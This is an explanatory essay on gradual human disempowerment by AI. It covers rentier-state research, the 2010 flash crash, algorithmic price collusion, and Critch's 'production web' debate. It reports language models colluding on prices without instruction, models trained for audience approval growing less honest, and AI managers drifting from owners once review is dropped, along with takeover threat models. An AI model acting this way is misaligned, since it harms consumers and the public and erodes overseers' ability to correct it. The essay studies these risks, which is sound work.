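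2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. These systems affect one another, so if one stops serving people, the others are more likely to stop too.
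6. If this continues, humanity could permanently lose its influence, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The first claim needs the word "roughly" because economies also pollute and governments start wars. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours defends the claim in *Gradual disempowerment* by pointing out that humanity has grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

The central idea is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government funded by income tax has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals even if its ministers care nothing for the public, because educated and healthy people earn more. But being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to cooperate. Enslaved people did much of the work in the American South before the Civil War and had almost no say in how it was run.

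### What changes when institutions no longer need people

Most households live on wages and spend them on things they want, so firms make those things. If AI does the same work for less, wages fall or jobs disappear. Firms then have more reason to sell to whoever still has money, such as the owners of AI companies, governments and other firms. People may also lose their role in business decisions, because a manager who takes a day to approve a purchase delays an AI system that could have made it in a second.

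How far wages would fall is uncertain. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) sets out economists' reasons for doubt. AI could raise productivity and so increase demand for the work that people still do, and it could create new jobs, as computers created IT support. These reasons become much weaker if AI and robots can do all work more cheaply than people.

**Culture.** People create songs, customs, news stories and political ideas, and choose which ones to repeat. An idea that ruins the lives of those who hold it spreads less easily, because they may drop it or fail to pass it on. This check is weak (foot-binding lasted for about a thousand years in China), and it depends on people doing the choosing. If AI systems write most of what people read, and other AI systems choose what to show them, an idea can spread without doing anyone any good. Media companies might use AI to make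 content increasingly addictive, and use the same methods to change how people vote.

**The state.** *Gradual Disempowerment* considers three things that governments need from citizens: taxes, service in the army and police, and work in the legal system. If AI firms produce most of a country's income, the government depends on them for tax revenue instead of on workers. As in an AI-assisted coup, machines could replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse orders. If AI drafts the laws and decides the cases, citizens may be unable to find out why a decision went against them, let alone overturn it. Such a state could be very efficient and might still hold elections, but it would have less to fear from the people who lost them.

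### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already need little tax from their citizens because they live on oil revenue. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces research on them to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government with a large income from abroad can grow without taxing its people, which makes it independent of them and leaves it with money to buy off or suppress its opponents. Scholars call such countries "rentier states" and summarise the theory as "no representation without taxation", reversing a slogan of the American Revolution.

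Oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, but comparing countries can mislead because a country's autocratic government may have causes that predate its oil industry. Haber and Menaldo (2009) therefore followed countries over long periods. They found that growing dependence on natural resources was not associated with weaker democracy or less complete transitions to it.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data, which started in 1800, and found that the relationship between oil and democratization depended on the period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the producers, or five times the rate when only countries with at least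 $500 of oil income per person were counted as producers.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. This timing is good evidence for the theory, because oil seems to have held back democracy only once the income went to the state. Ranjit Lall later corrected Haber and Menaldo's analysis for missing data and also found a negative effect on democracy only after the nationalisations.

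There is also evidence from countries whose oil is running out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries where production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That figure overstates the support for the theory, because many countries without oil also became more democratic in those decades. Relative to the general trend among the 36, democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points after 15 years, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell soon after the peak and pro-democracy protests increased, as the theory predicts. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about calling oil the cause, and even after the peak these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

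Smith and Waldner, however, argue that the "resource curse" is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they say, it may reflect survivorship bias, since the statistics include the small oil monarchies that lasted as separate states. Elsewhere they find that oil may even have helped new democracies to last. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. Guyana found oil much more recently, and Swenson and Schmoll conclude that oil has not transformed politics there in the way the theory suggests.

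*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though the link varied a good deal by region and by a country's institutions. The fairest reading of the whole literature is probably that governments that don't need their citizens' taxes are somewhat less likely to become democratic, but that established institutions can withstand a lot of oil money.

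The evidence from oil states supports the direction of the argument about taxes and AI, but not the conclusion that citizens would lose all influence. It also tests only part of the argument, because oil states still need workers. When Iran's oil workers went on strike in 1978, production collapsed, and the Shah fled a few months later. If machines had run the oil fields, those workers could not have stopped production by striking.

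### Why competitors would drop human review

People could refuse to hand over decisions to AI, but competition is the main reason to doubt that they would. Consider two insurance companies that use AI to decide claims. Employees at both companies review the AI's decisions before sending any letters. This review is slow and expensive. If both companies keep it, each earns 10 million a year. If only one drops it, that company can charge less and take customers from the other, so it earns 12 million and the other earns 4 million. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, mistakes damage the whole industry's reputation, and each earns 6 million.

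| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| **A drops review** | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Company A earns 2 million more by dropping its review, whatever B does. If B keeps its review, A earns 12 million by dropping its own and 10 million by keeping it. If B drops its review, A earns 6 million by dropping its own and 4 million by keeping it. The same is true for B, so both drop their reviews and earn 6 million each, although each would have earned 10 million if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

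Each company drops its review on purpose, but neither intends to create an industry without human oversight. Both might prefer to restore review, but doing so alone would put either company at too great a disadvantage.

Real companies compete repeatedly, which can help. If A expects B to retaliate next year, dropping the review gains A 2 million once and then costs it 4 million every year. Two companies that watch each other closely might then both keep their reviews. This is much harder with fifty companies, some of them abroad, or when outsiders can't see whether a review is thorough or a formality.

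The example also assumes that the companies themselves are worse off when both drop the review. Suppose each would earn 11 instead of 6, because the cost of the mistakes falls on customers whose claims the AI wrongly refuses. The companies would then welcome the change and probably lobby against any rule that reversed it. Kulveit and colleagues' fourth claim applies here, because the insurance market already rewarded unfair refusals to some extent, and an AI system could find many more claims to refuse unfairly than a human claims department could.

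80,000 Hours points out that the first companies and politicians to adopt AI would feel successful, not that they were losing power, and their rivals would copy them. The loss would become clear only later, perhaps when a board overruled its AI system's strategy and watched the share price fall because the system's plan had been better.

### Repairs that move the problem

When one institution fails people, they can try to use another to correct it. Voters can tell a government to regulate companies, and journalists can expose a corrupt government. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that this often puts a greater burden on an institution that AI is weakening too.

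Redistribution is the clearest case. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a comfortable income. This solves the immediate economic problem, but people who used to have an employer, savings and perhaps a trade union now depend on the state for everything, and the state no longer needs their taxes. If a later government cuts the payments, they can't strike. They can vote, but they would rely on elections much more than before, and the companies funding the payments would have a great deal of influence over the government.

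Redistribution may still be a good policy, since people without wages need another source of income. But it protects their standard of living better than it protects their power. The Gulf monarchies are a partial example. They have used oil money to give many citizens a high standard of living while allowing them very little say in government.

Harm can also spread from one institution to another when nobody is trying to repair the first. Rich companies can pay for political campaigns and buy newspapers, and voters who get their news from those papers may elect governments that favour the companies. This happened before AI, but AI would add to the problem if it reduced people's influence in business, politics and culture at the same time, because people have usually used their influence in one of these areas to defend themselves against another.

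### How much influence would be left?

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even grow richer, but their share of economic power shrinks. If a family's income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, the family can buy twice as much. But its share of all spending falls to a tenth of what it was, so firms have less reason to care what it wants.

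In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even what they need. AI companies might outbid them for land, energy and water, much as rich newcomers can price local people out of a town. Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment, because people with a tiny share of economic and political power would struggle to stop it. Relative disempowerment would also be easier to overlook, since living standards would be rising.

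A simple calculation suggests how quickly people's influence could shrink. Suppose people make all the important decisions today, and every year they hand a tenth of those they still make to AI. Their share falls to 90% after one year and 81% after two, drops below half in the seventh year, and is about 12% after twenty. Of every hundred decisions they originally made, they give up ten in the first year but only slightly more than one in the twentieth, so the change becomes less noticeable over time.

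This assumes that people never take a decision back. If each year they also reclaimed 5% of the decisions AI was making, they would still have about 36% after twenty years, and their share would never fall below a third. Whether people can reverse a handover matters as much as how fast they hand decisions over. It also matters which decisions they keep. By Sienicki and Sienicki's test, people who made only 12% of decisions would not be permanently disempowered if they could still revise the arrangement, for instance by switching the systems off.

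Even a permanent handover would not have to be bad. 80,000 Hours says that a society might be happy under benevolent AI management, or that people might knowingly choose to leave the future to AI. It worries about a handover that few people would have endorsed, but is very uncertain how likely that is.

### Many small harms and one shock

Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that go on working but stop serving people. AI could also weaken institutions until they break. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

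A hospital with 100 spare beds can cope with an outbreak that fills 50 of them. If a cyberattack has closed 30 beds and a staff shortage another 30, only 40 remain, and the same outbreak overwhelms the hospital. Neither the cyberattack nor the shortage would have been a disaster alone. Kasirzadeh thinks economies, democracies and public trust could lose their spare capacity in a similar way.

The two kinds of risk also spread differently. Decisive risk comes from a single superintelligent system that can reach every important part of society and gains power with each step. Accumulative risk comes from many AI systems that each affect only some parts of society, and the harms reinforce one another. For example, a government might increase surveillance, which leads citizens to resist, which leads the government to increase surveillance again.

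Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what has happened. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

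Unlike the gradual handover, this story involves people with hostile aims, since someone presumably launches the cyberattack. But the attackers may want only money or a military advantage, in which case nobody intends the end of civilisation. The trigger also fits the theory poorly, because Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, and blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. A more convincing example would start with a shock that countries have survived before, such as a banking crisis, and show why they could not survive it this time.

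### A crisis made of several crises

Bales develops a similar idea under the name "polycrisis", meaning several crises that make one another worse. He assumes a world without superintelligent schemers, where many countries and companies share power and change is slow enough for people to follow. He argues that AI could still cause an existential catastrophe in this world, because it could cause several kinds of harm that interact and together destroy humanity's long-term potential.

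For the second step, he suggests four ways in which harm from AI could leave society less able to deal with further harm:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Dealing with one emergency uses up the money, staff and attention that the next one needs, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have the least reason to.
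- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Bales regards his work as complementary to Kasirzadeh's. Both think that harms which look separate can add up to an existential catastrophe. In Kasirzadeh's account, these harms weaken society, which then collapses after a shock. Bales mentions that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war, but he concentrates on three other outcomes, in each of which somebody or something runs the world.

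One outcome is extreme concentration of power, in which a few people, companies or countries use AI to control everyone else. Another is "systemic control loss", in which the most powerful groups have handed most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests and pursue crude measures such as GDP. This is close to what Christiano describes, as do Kulveit and colleagues. The third is an AI takeover, which would be easier in a society that had already given AI systems a great deal of power and could no longer agree on how to respond. Two of the three outcomes can therefore involve an intending agent, even though the crisis that led to them had none. Social conditions could create the opportunity before any intention forms, as in colonial Queensland, where demand for wool came before any policy of killing.

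Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways things might go well. He acknowledges, for example, that harms can offset one another, since dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation that also reduces other harms from AI. His argument therefore can't show that harmful interactions are more likely than helpful ones.

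### Collapse and quiet loss of influence

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, groups Kasirzadeh with Kulveit and colleagues because both assume that AI will keep advancing without interruption. But the catastrophes they describe end very differently.

| | Collapse | Quiet loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a triggering event? | Yes, such as widespread blackouts | Not necessarily |
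| What happens to the economy? | It breaks down | It keeps running and may grow |
| What happens to the AI systems? | Many fail | They make most of the decisions |
| Why can't people recover? | They can no longer rebuild | Institutions no longer respond to them |

Permanence is hard to establish in both cases. People have rebuilt after earlier civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread to all the others. That explains why a collapse could be global, but not why the survivors could never recover. For the quiet case to be permanent, people would have to be unable to change a system that still worked, and it is hard to explain why they could not do so over centuries.

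A collapse that destroyed the data centres would cause enormous suffering, but it might also prevent a permanent loss of control, because the survivors would be making their own decisions again. An automated state with backup power, secure networks and plentiful supplies could withstand almost any shock, but this would also make the state harder for its citizens to change.

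## Have automated systems already caused harm that nobody intended?

Nobody can yet test whether AI will slowly take over economies and governments. But companies have used simpler automated systems in markets for decades, and some of these systems have together caused harm that none of their makers intended.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Investors had been nervous all day about Greek government debt, but no news arrived that could explain such a sudden fall.

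The trouble began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000, and all trading in it took place on the computers of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Two US regulators published an official account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length. It runs roughly as follows, in New York time:

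1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in its shares. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
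3. The high-frequency traders didn't want to hold many contracts, so they began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but ended up with only about 200 more than before.
4. By 2:45:28 there were orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.
5. The exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

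The fund's program was risky because a high volume of trading doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, although no more buyers want to keep the contracts than before. The exchange disputed that the fund was to blame, pointing out that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the worst three and a half minutes.

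Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders also behaved as usual, trading in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000.

Some shares fell much further than the index. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Dealers had left placeholder offers to buy at a cent, never expecting anyone to accept. When the serious offers ran out, automatic sell orders were matched with the placeholders. Bart Chilton, a member of one of the regulatory commissions, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

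### Did one trader cause it?

Five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home, with manipulating the market on that day and many others. He placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, and Sarao bought cheaply. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted switching on his main spoofing program about 14 times on 6 May 2010. While it ran, its orders made up, on average, over a fifth of all sell orders on the exchange's books.

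Fortune's *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that the trader had pleaded guilty to contributing to the crash. But the facts he admitted don't include causing the crash, and the spoofing count concerned a day in 2014. The judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison and a year of home confinement, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020).

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a separate paper also called *The Flash Crash*, analysed the E-mini orders millisecond by millisecond and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His program kept its fake orders away from the current price, and they found that orders at that distance had almost no effect on later prices. They can't rule out that other programs were watching for orders like his. However, Sarao switched the program on about 3,650 times in just over four years, but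 the market crashed like this only once in that time.

Even if his orders did trigger the crash, Sarao didn't intend it. He wanted prices to dip so that he could buy, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that nobody could have foreseen that his trading would cause a collapse. As with the factory owner who hoped to buy farmland cheaply, we should also ask what would have happened without him, and there would probably still have been a crash.

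### Could anyone pause an economy?

The five-second pause is the most likely reason the fall stopped. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that buyers may instead have returned because they could trust the data again. Price reports for a popular fund had fallen about 90 seconds behind, and shortly after the pause the reporting system began labeling them as late.

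The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those before the crash. Someone who had sold Accenture shares for a cent got them back, but someone who had sold at half price did not. Within weeks, regulators began to introduce trading pauses for individual shares, although these did not prevent another, smaller flash crash in August 2015.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, give the flash crash as an example of harm for which no one in particular is primarily responsible. They note that people were able to reverse the damage, but warn that this may not always be possible. The first intervention was automatic, because events moved too fast for anyone to step in, and it happened only because people had foreseen the danger and built a safeguard in advance. The safeguard worked because every E-mini trade passed through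 one company's computers, and no company or government has a similar safeguard for a whole economy.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Competition normally keeps prices down because a firm that charges too much loses customers. Two firms can avoid this by agreeing to keep prices high, which is illegal in most countries. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that two pricing programs can arrive at high prices without any agreement.

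In their simulated market, each product costs $1 to make, and customers prefer the cheaper product but not overwhelmingly. With up to 100 customers per round, their demand formula gives these approximate profits:

| Prices | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.93 | $34 | $34 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.93 | $41 | $20 |

When both firms charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so economists call this the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.93. If both firms charge $1.93, A can earn an extra $7 in one round by cutting its price to $1.66. But if B responds and both end up at $1.47, A earns $12 less per round than before the cut.

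The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table estimating the long-run profit from charging each possible price, given the pair of prices charged in the previous round. A program usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random. After each round, it revised the estimate for the price it had just charged, based on the profit it had made and the highest estimate given the new pair of prices.

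Suppose one program cuts its price and the other responds with low prices for several rounds. The first program's estimate of the profit from cutting falls, so it cuts less often. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. After a price cut, both kept prices low for a limited period, then gradually raised them. Nobody had programmed them to punish each other. This retaliation hurts customers by keeping prices high, although retaliation might have helped the two insurance companies keep their human reviews.

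Critics doubted that this would happen in practice, because such programs need very long training and competitors can easily exploit them.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. A station might adopt the software because its market was already changing, so they used adoption decisions by brand headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

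In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same colleagues reported that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9%, but only where stations had competitors. If the software had simply helped stations set better prices, those without competitors should have gained too. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, though it can't show what the programs were doing or what their owners wanted. Clark and Ershov (2023) raise the possibility of collusion among businesses that buy the same software. If a supplier coordinated its customers' prices, it would be an intending agent of the overcharging. There is no direct evidence that any supplier or petrol brand coordinated prices.

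### Language models that fear a price war

Language models don't need the long training that made critics doubt Calvano's programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in charge of rival firms for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano's. Each copy received recent prices and its own sales, and could write notes for its use in the next round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The models could communicate only through their prices.

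The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that profit came first, while another mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher under the first version, and total profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could have made. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the result also holds for GPT-5.2.

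To find out why, Fish and colleagues read the models' notes, some of which warned against starting a price war. They then went back to earlier points in the simulation, replaced a model's notes with such a warning, and let the simulation continue. The model set substantially higher prices, so the warnings about price wars were one cause of the high prices.

A company that used such a model might truthfully say it never intended to collude. It's harder to say this of the model, which wrote down a plan to avoid price wars and acted on it. By Dennett's test, the model may have intended high prices as a means to profit, though its user asked only for profit.

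Later studies have found similar behaviour in other markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided the products among themselves, again without communicating directly. It also describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. The platforms and sellers had no agreement, but shoppers still lost out.

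### Why competition law struggles

Competition law mostly covers agreements. Two petrol station managers break the law if they meet and fix a price, but usually not if each watches the other's sign and decides not to start a price war, because companies have to be free to take their rivals' prices into account. Courts have been able to tolerate this gap partly because people find it hard to keep prices high without talking. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, suggest that if programs are better than people at doing this, the traditional legal tools may need rethinking.

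Banning instructions to collude wouldn't help much, since the language models needed none. Regulators would also struggle to list forbidden phrases, because a reminder about profit can raise prices. In remarks that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Prosecutors may well reject that excuse, but they would still have to show that the law forbids what the model did.

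### Training models to win approval

A company can also use AI to write its advertising and train the AI on whatever customers like best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this affects honesty. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch to represent competition that makes people sacrifice things they value.

El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and another AI, playing 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of these simulated people preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They instructed the models to be truthful.

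The table gives some results for the second method. "Extra wins" means how far above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version.

| Task and problem | Model | Extra wins (percentage points) | Problem rate before | Problem rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
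| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false statements were often small. One trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. El and Zou measured five kinds of problem, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the rate rose in nine out of ten cases. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular while spreading less disinformation.

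The percentage increases in the paper's summary sound more dramatic than these rates. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The summary also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. That supports the finding about persuasion, but the experiment wasn't a real market. Each model competed only with its own earlier version, no buyer could return a product, and no opponent could answer a false claim. The experiment shows that training for an audience's approval can make a model less honest, much as training for a grader's approval can. It doesn't show whether competition would force every company to train its models this way. El and Zou think companies have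 a reason to, because the public bears most of the harm from deception.

The harm stayed in the laboratory, so nobody had to stop it. El and Zou used another AI model to look for false claims, and a company could do the same before publishing. This would work only if the checker didn't make the same mistakes as the writer.

### When the checker has the same blind spot

Suppose two AI systems check a document, and each misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one error in a hundred will get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing, and one error in ten will still get through.

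Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two models would match by chance only a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, even when different companies had made them. The figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, but it means that agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right than it looks.

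Companies can end up with similar models without intending to, because each buys the best model it can find, and the best models resemble one another. Something similar happened in the flash crash, when many high-frequency traders' systems detected the sudden fall and stopped trading in shares. Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the firms left the market with even fewer buyers.

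### Why the damage stayed limited

Automated systems can do collective harm that nobody intends. In the flash crash, though, people outside the systems could easily see that something was wrong. Investors knew that Accenture's shares were worth more than a cent, and they had the money to buy them. The exchanges could cancel trades, and they wanted to, because a market that people don't trust loses business.

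The petrol stations are a more worrying precedent. Drivers had no competitive price to compare with the one on the sign, and economists needed detailed price data to find the increase. The companies best placed to stop it were earning more because of it. Harm of this kind could spread widely before anyone with power had a reason to object.

Even so, none of these systems took away people's power to intervene. A government could still cap prices or ban the software, and drivers could vote for a government that would.

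## Does gradual loss of control need a misaligned or power-seeking agent after all?

Trading programs and petrol-pricing software have done harm that nobody intended, but people could still have switched them off. Andrew Critch thinks that automated firms could do far greater harm in a similar way, and that eventually nobody could stop them. His critics reply that this could happen only if the firms' AI systems were already failing their owners. If they are right, the gradual account is partly about misaligned AI.

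### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells a story about what he calls the "production web":

1. Technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it, and some automate even the chief executive.
2. The most automated firms make deals faster than the others, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually the firms in mining, construction, energy and robotic manufacturing can supply everything they need among themselves.
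3. One firm develops software that does engineers' work. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. Banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that it is hard to prove in court that the firms harm consumers.
5. Company directors can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people are sure that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down.
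6. The firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Humanity dies out.

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends with extinction. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand regular reports from the firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the firms down, but that would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

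Critch calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it continues no matter who fills the roles. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Talking the whole group out of going may be easier than keeping one person away while the rest go.

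The example is misleading in one respect, because the walkers all want to reach the restaurant, whereas nobody in the production web wants the result. The web keeps going because a firm that holds back loses business to one that doesn't. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, which brings a system back on course after a disturbance, but he advises against treating the process itself as an agent.

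He also applies the idea to war. In his example, two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and each threatens to destroy the other if its system detects one. A false alarm then starts a war that kills everyone. It makes little difference whether machines launch the weapons or officers do so on standing orders, because both depend on the same policy of deterring threats with threats.

### At which decision do the owners lose?

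Paul Christiano, who had published his own slow scenario in 2019, raised the main objection in the comments on Critch's story. He agreed that competition would make firms automate, produce a great deal and reinvest most of their earnings. But an AI system that served the firm's shareholders would do the same and still give them the proceeds when they asked. If food ran short, it would try as hard to secure food as to secure electricity. If the directors were confused, it would explain what was happening. Christiano therefore asked Critch to describe the decisions that would lead a firm with such a system to stop benefiting people.

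Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. If an AI manager decides as its owners would wish 99.99% of the time, it has about a 37% chance of getting 10,000 independent decisions in a row right, and practically no chance of getting a million right. A nearly perfect system will therefore make mistakes, but they need not add up to a disaster. Human managers make mistakes all the time, and companies survive because people correct many of them. Small errors become dangerous if they mostly push in the same direction and nobody corrects them.

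Critch also explained why the corrections might stop. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct it when it has misread their wishes. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to act without them. It warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they accept this because their rivals are doing the same. Every board would like the others to keep the meetings, but they can't agree to do so, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

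In this account, the owners themselves make the fatal decision. Christiano answered that the system was still misaligned. If it keeps the directors happy at each step while drifting further from what they really want, it is a central example of the problem that alignment research tries to solve. A system that truly served them would keep serving them after they stopped checking.

Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the meetings take. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and what follows is mostly due to competition. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, it was badly misaligned from the start.

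Some of the dispute is about what "misaligned" means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a misaligned system as one prone to behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. An AI manager that raises profits by draining a region's groundwater could be aligned with its owners but misaligned with the region. In Critch's similar description, the production web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, but each part serves the people who deal with it well enough that they let it keep running.

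Owners can also lose through other owners' decisions, which answers Christiano's question without requiring a misaligned AI. If each of the twenty factories on the river had a perfectly faithful AI manager, each might still discharge its 5 kilograms of solvent, because its owner would gain from it and one factory's share would hurt nobody by itself. If the owners all lived downstream, the combined discharge could make them all ill. Critch confirmed that he had this sort of problem in mind.

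But faithful managers would also tell their owners about the solvent, and the owners could ask for a stricter limit. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, made this argument about governments. By his figures, China, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan account for about two-fifths of the world economy and a larger share of AI and computing. These powers are willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Faithful AI advisers would warn their leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them too. Shulman thinks their motive to cooperate would be more like their motive to avoid nuclear war than their motive to slow climate change.

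Critch was less confident, putting the chance at 10% or more that rival cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out against its will this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at about 3% at most. Both figures are his personal judgements from 2021.

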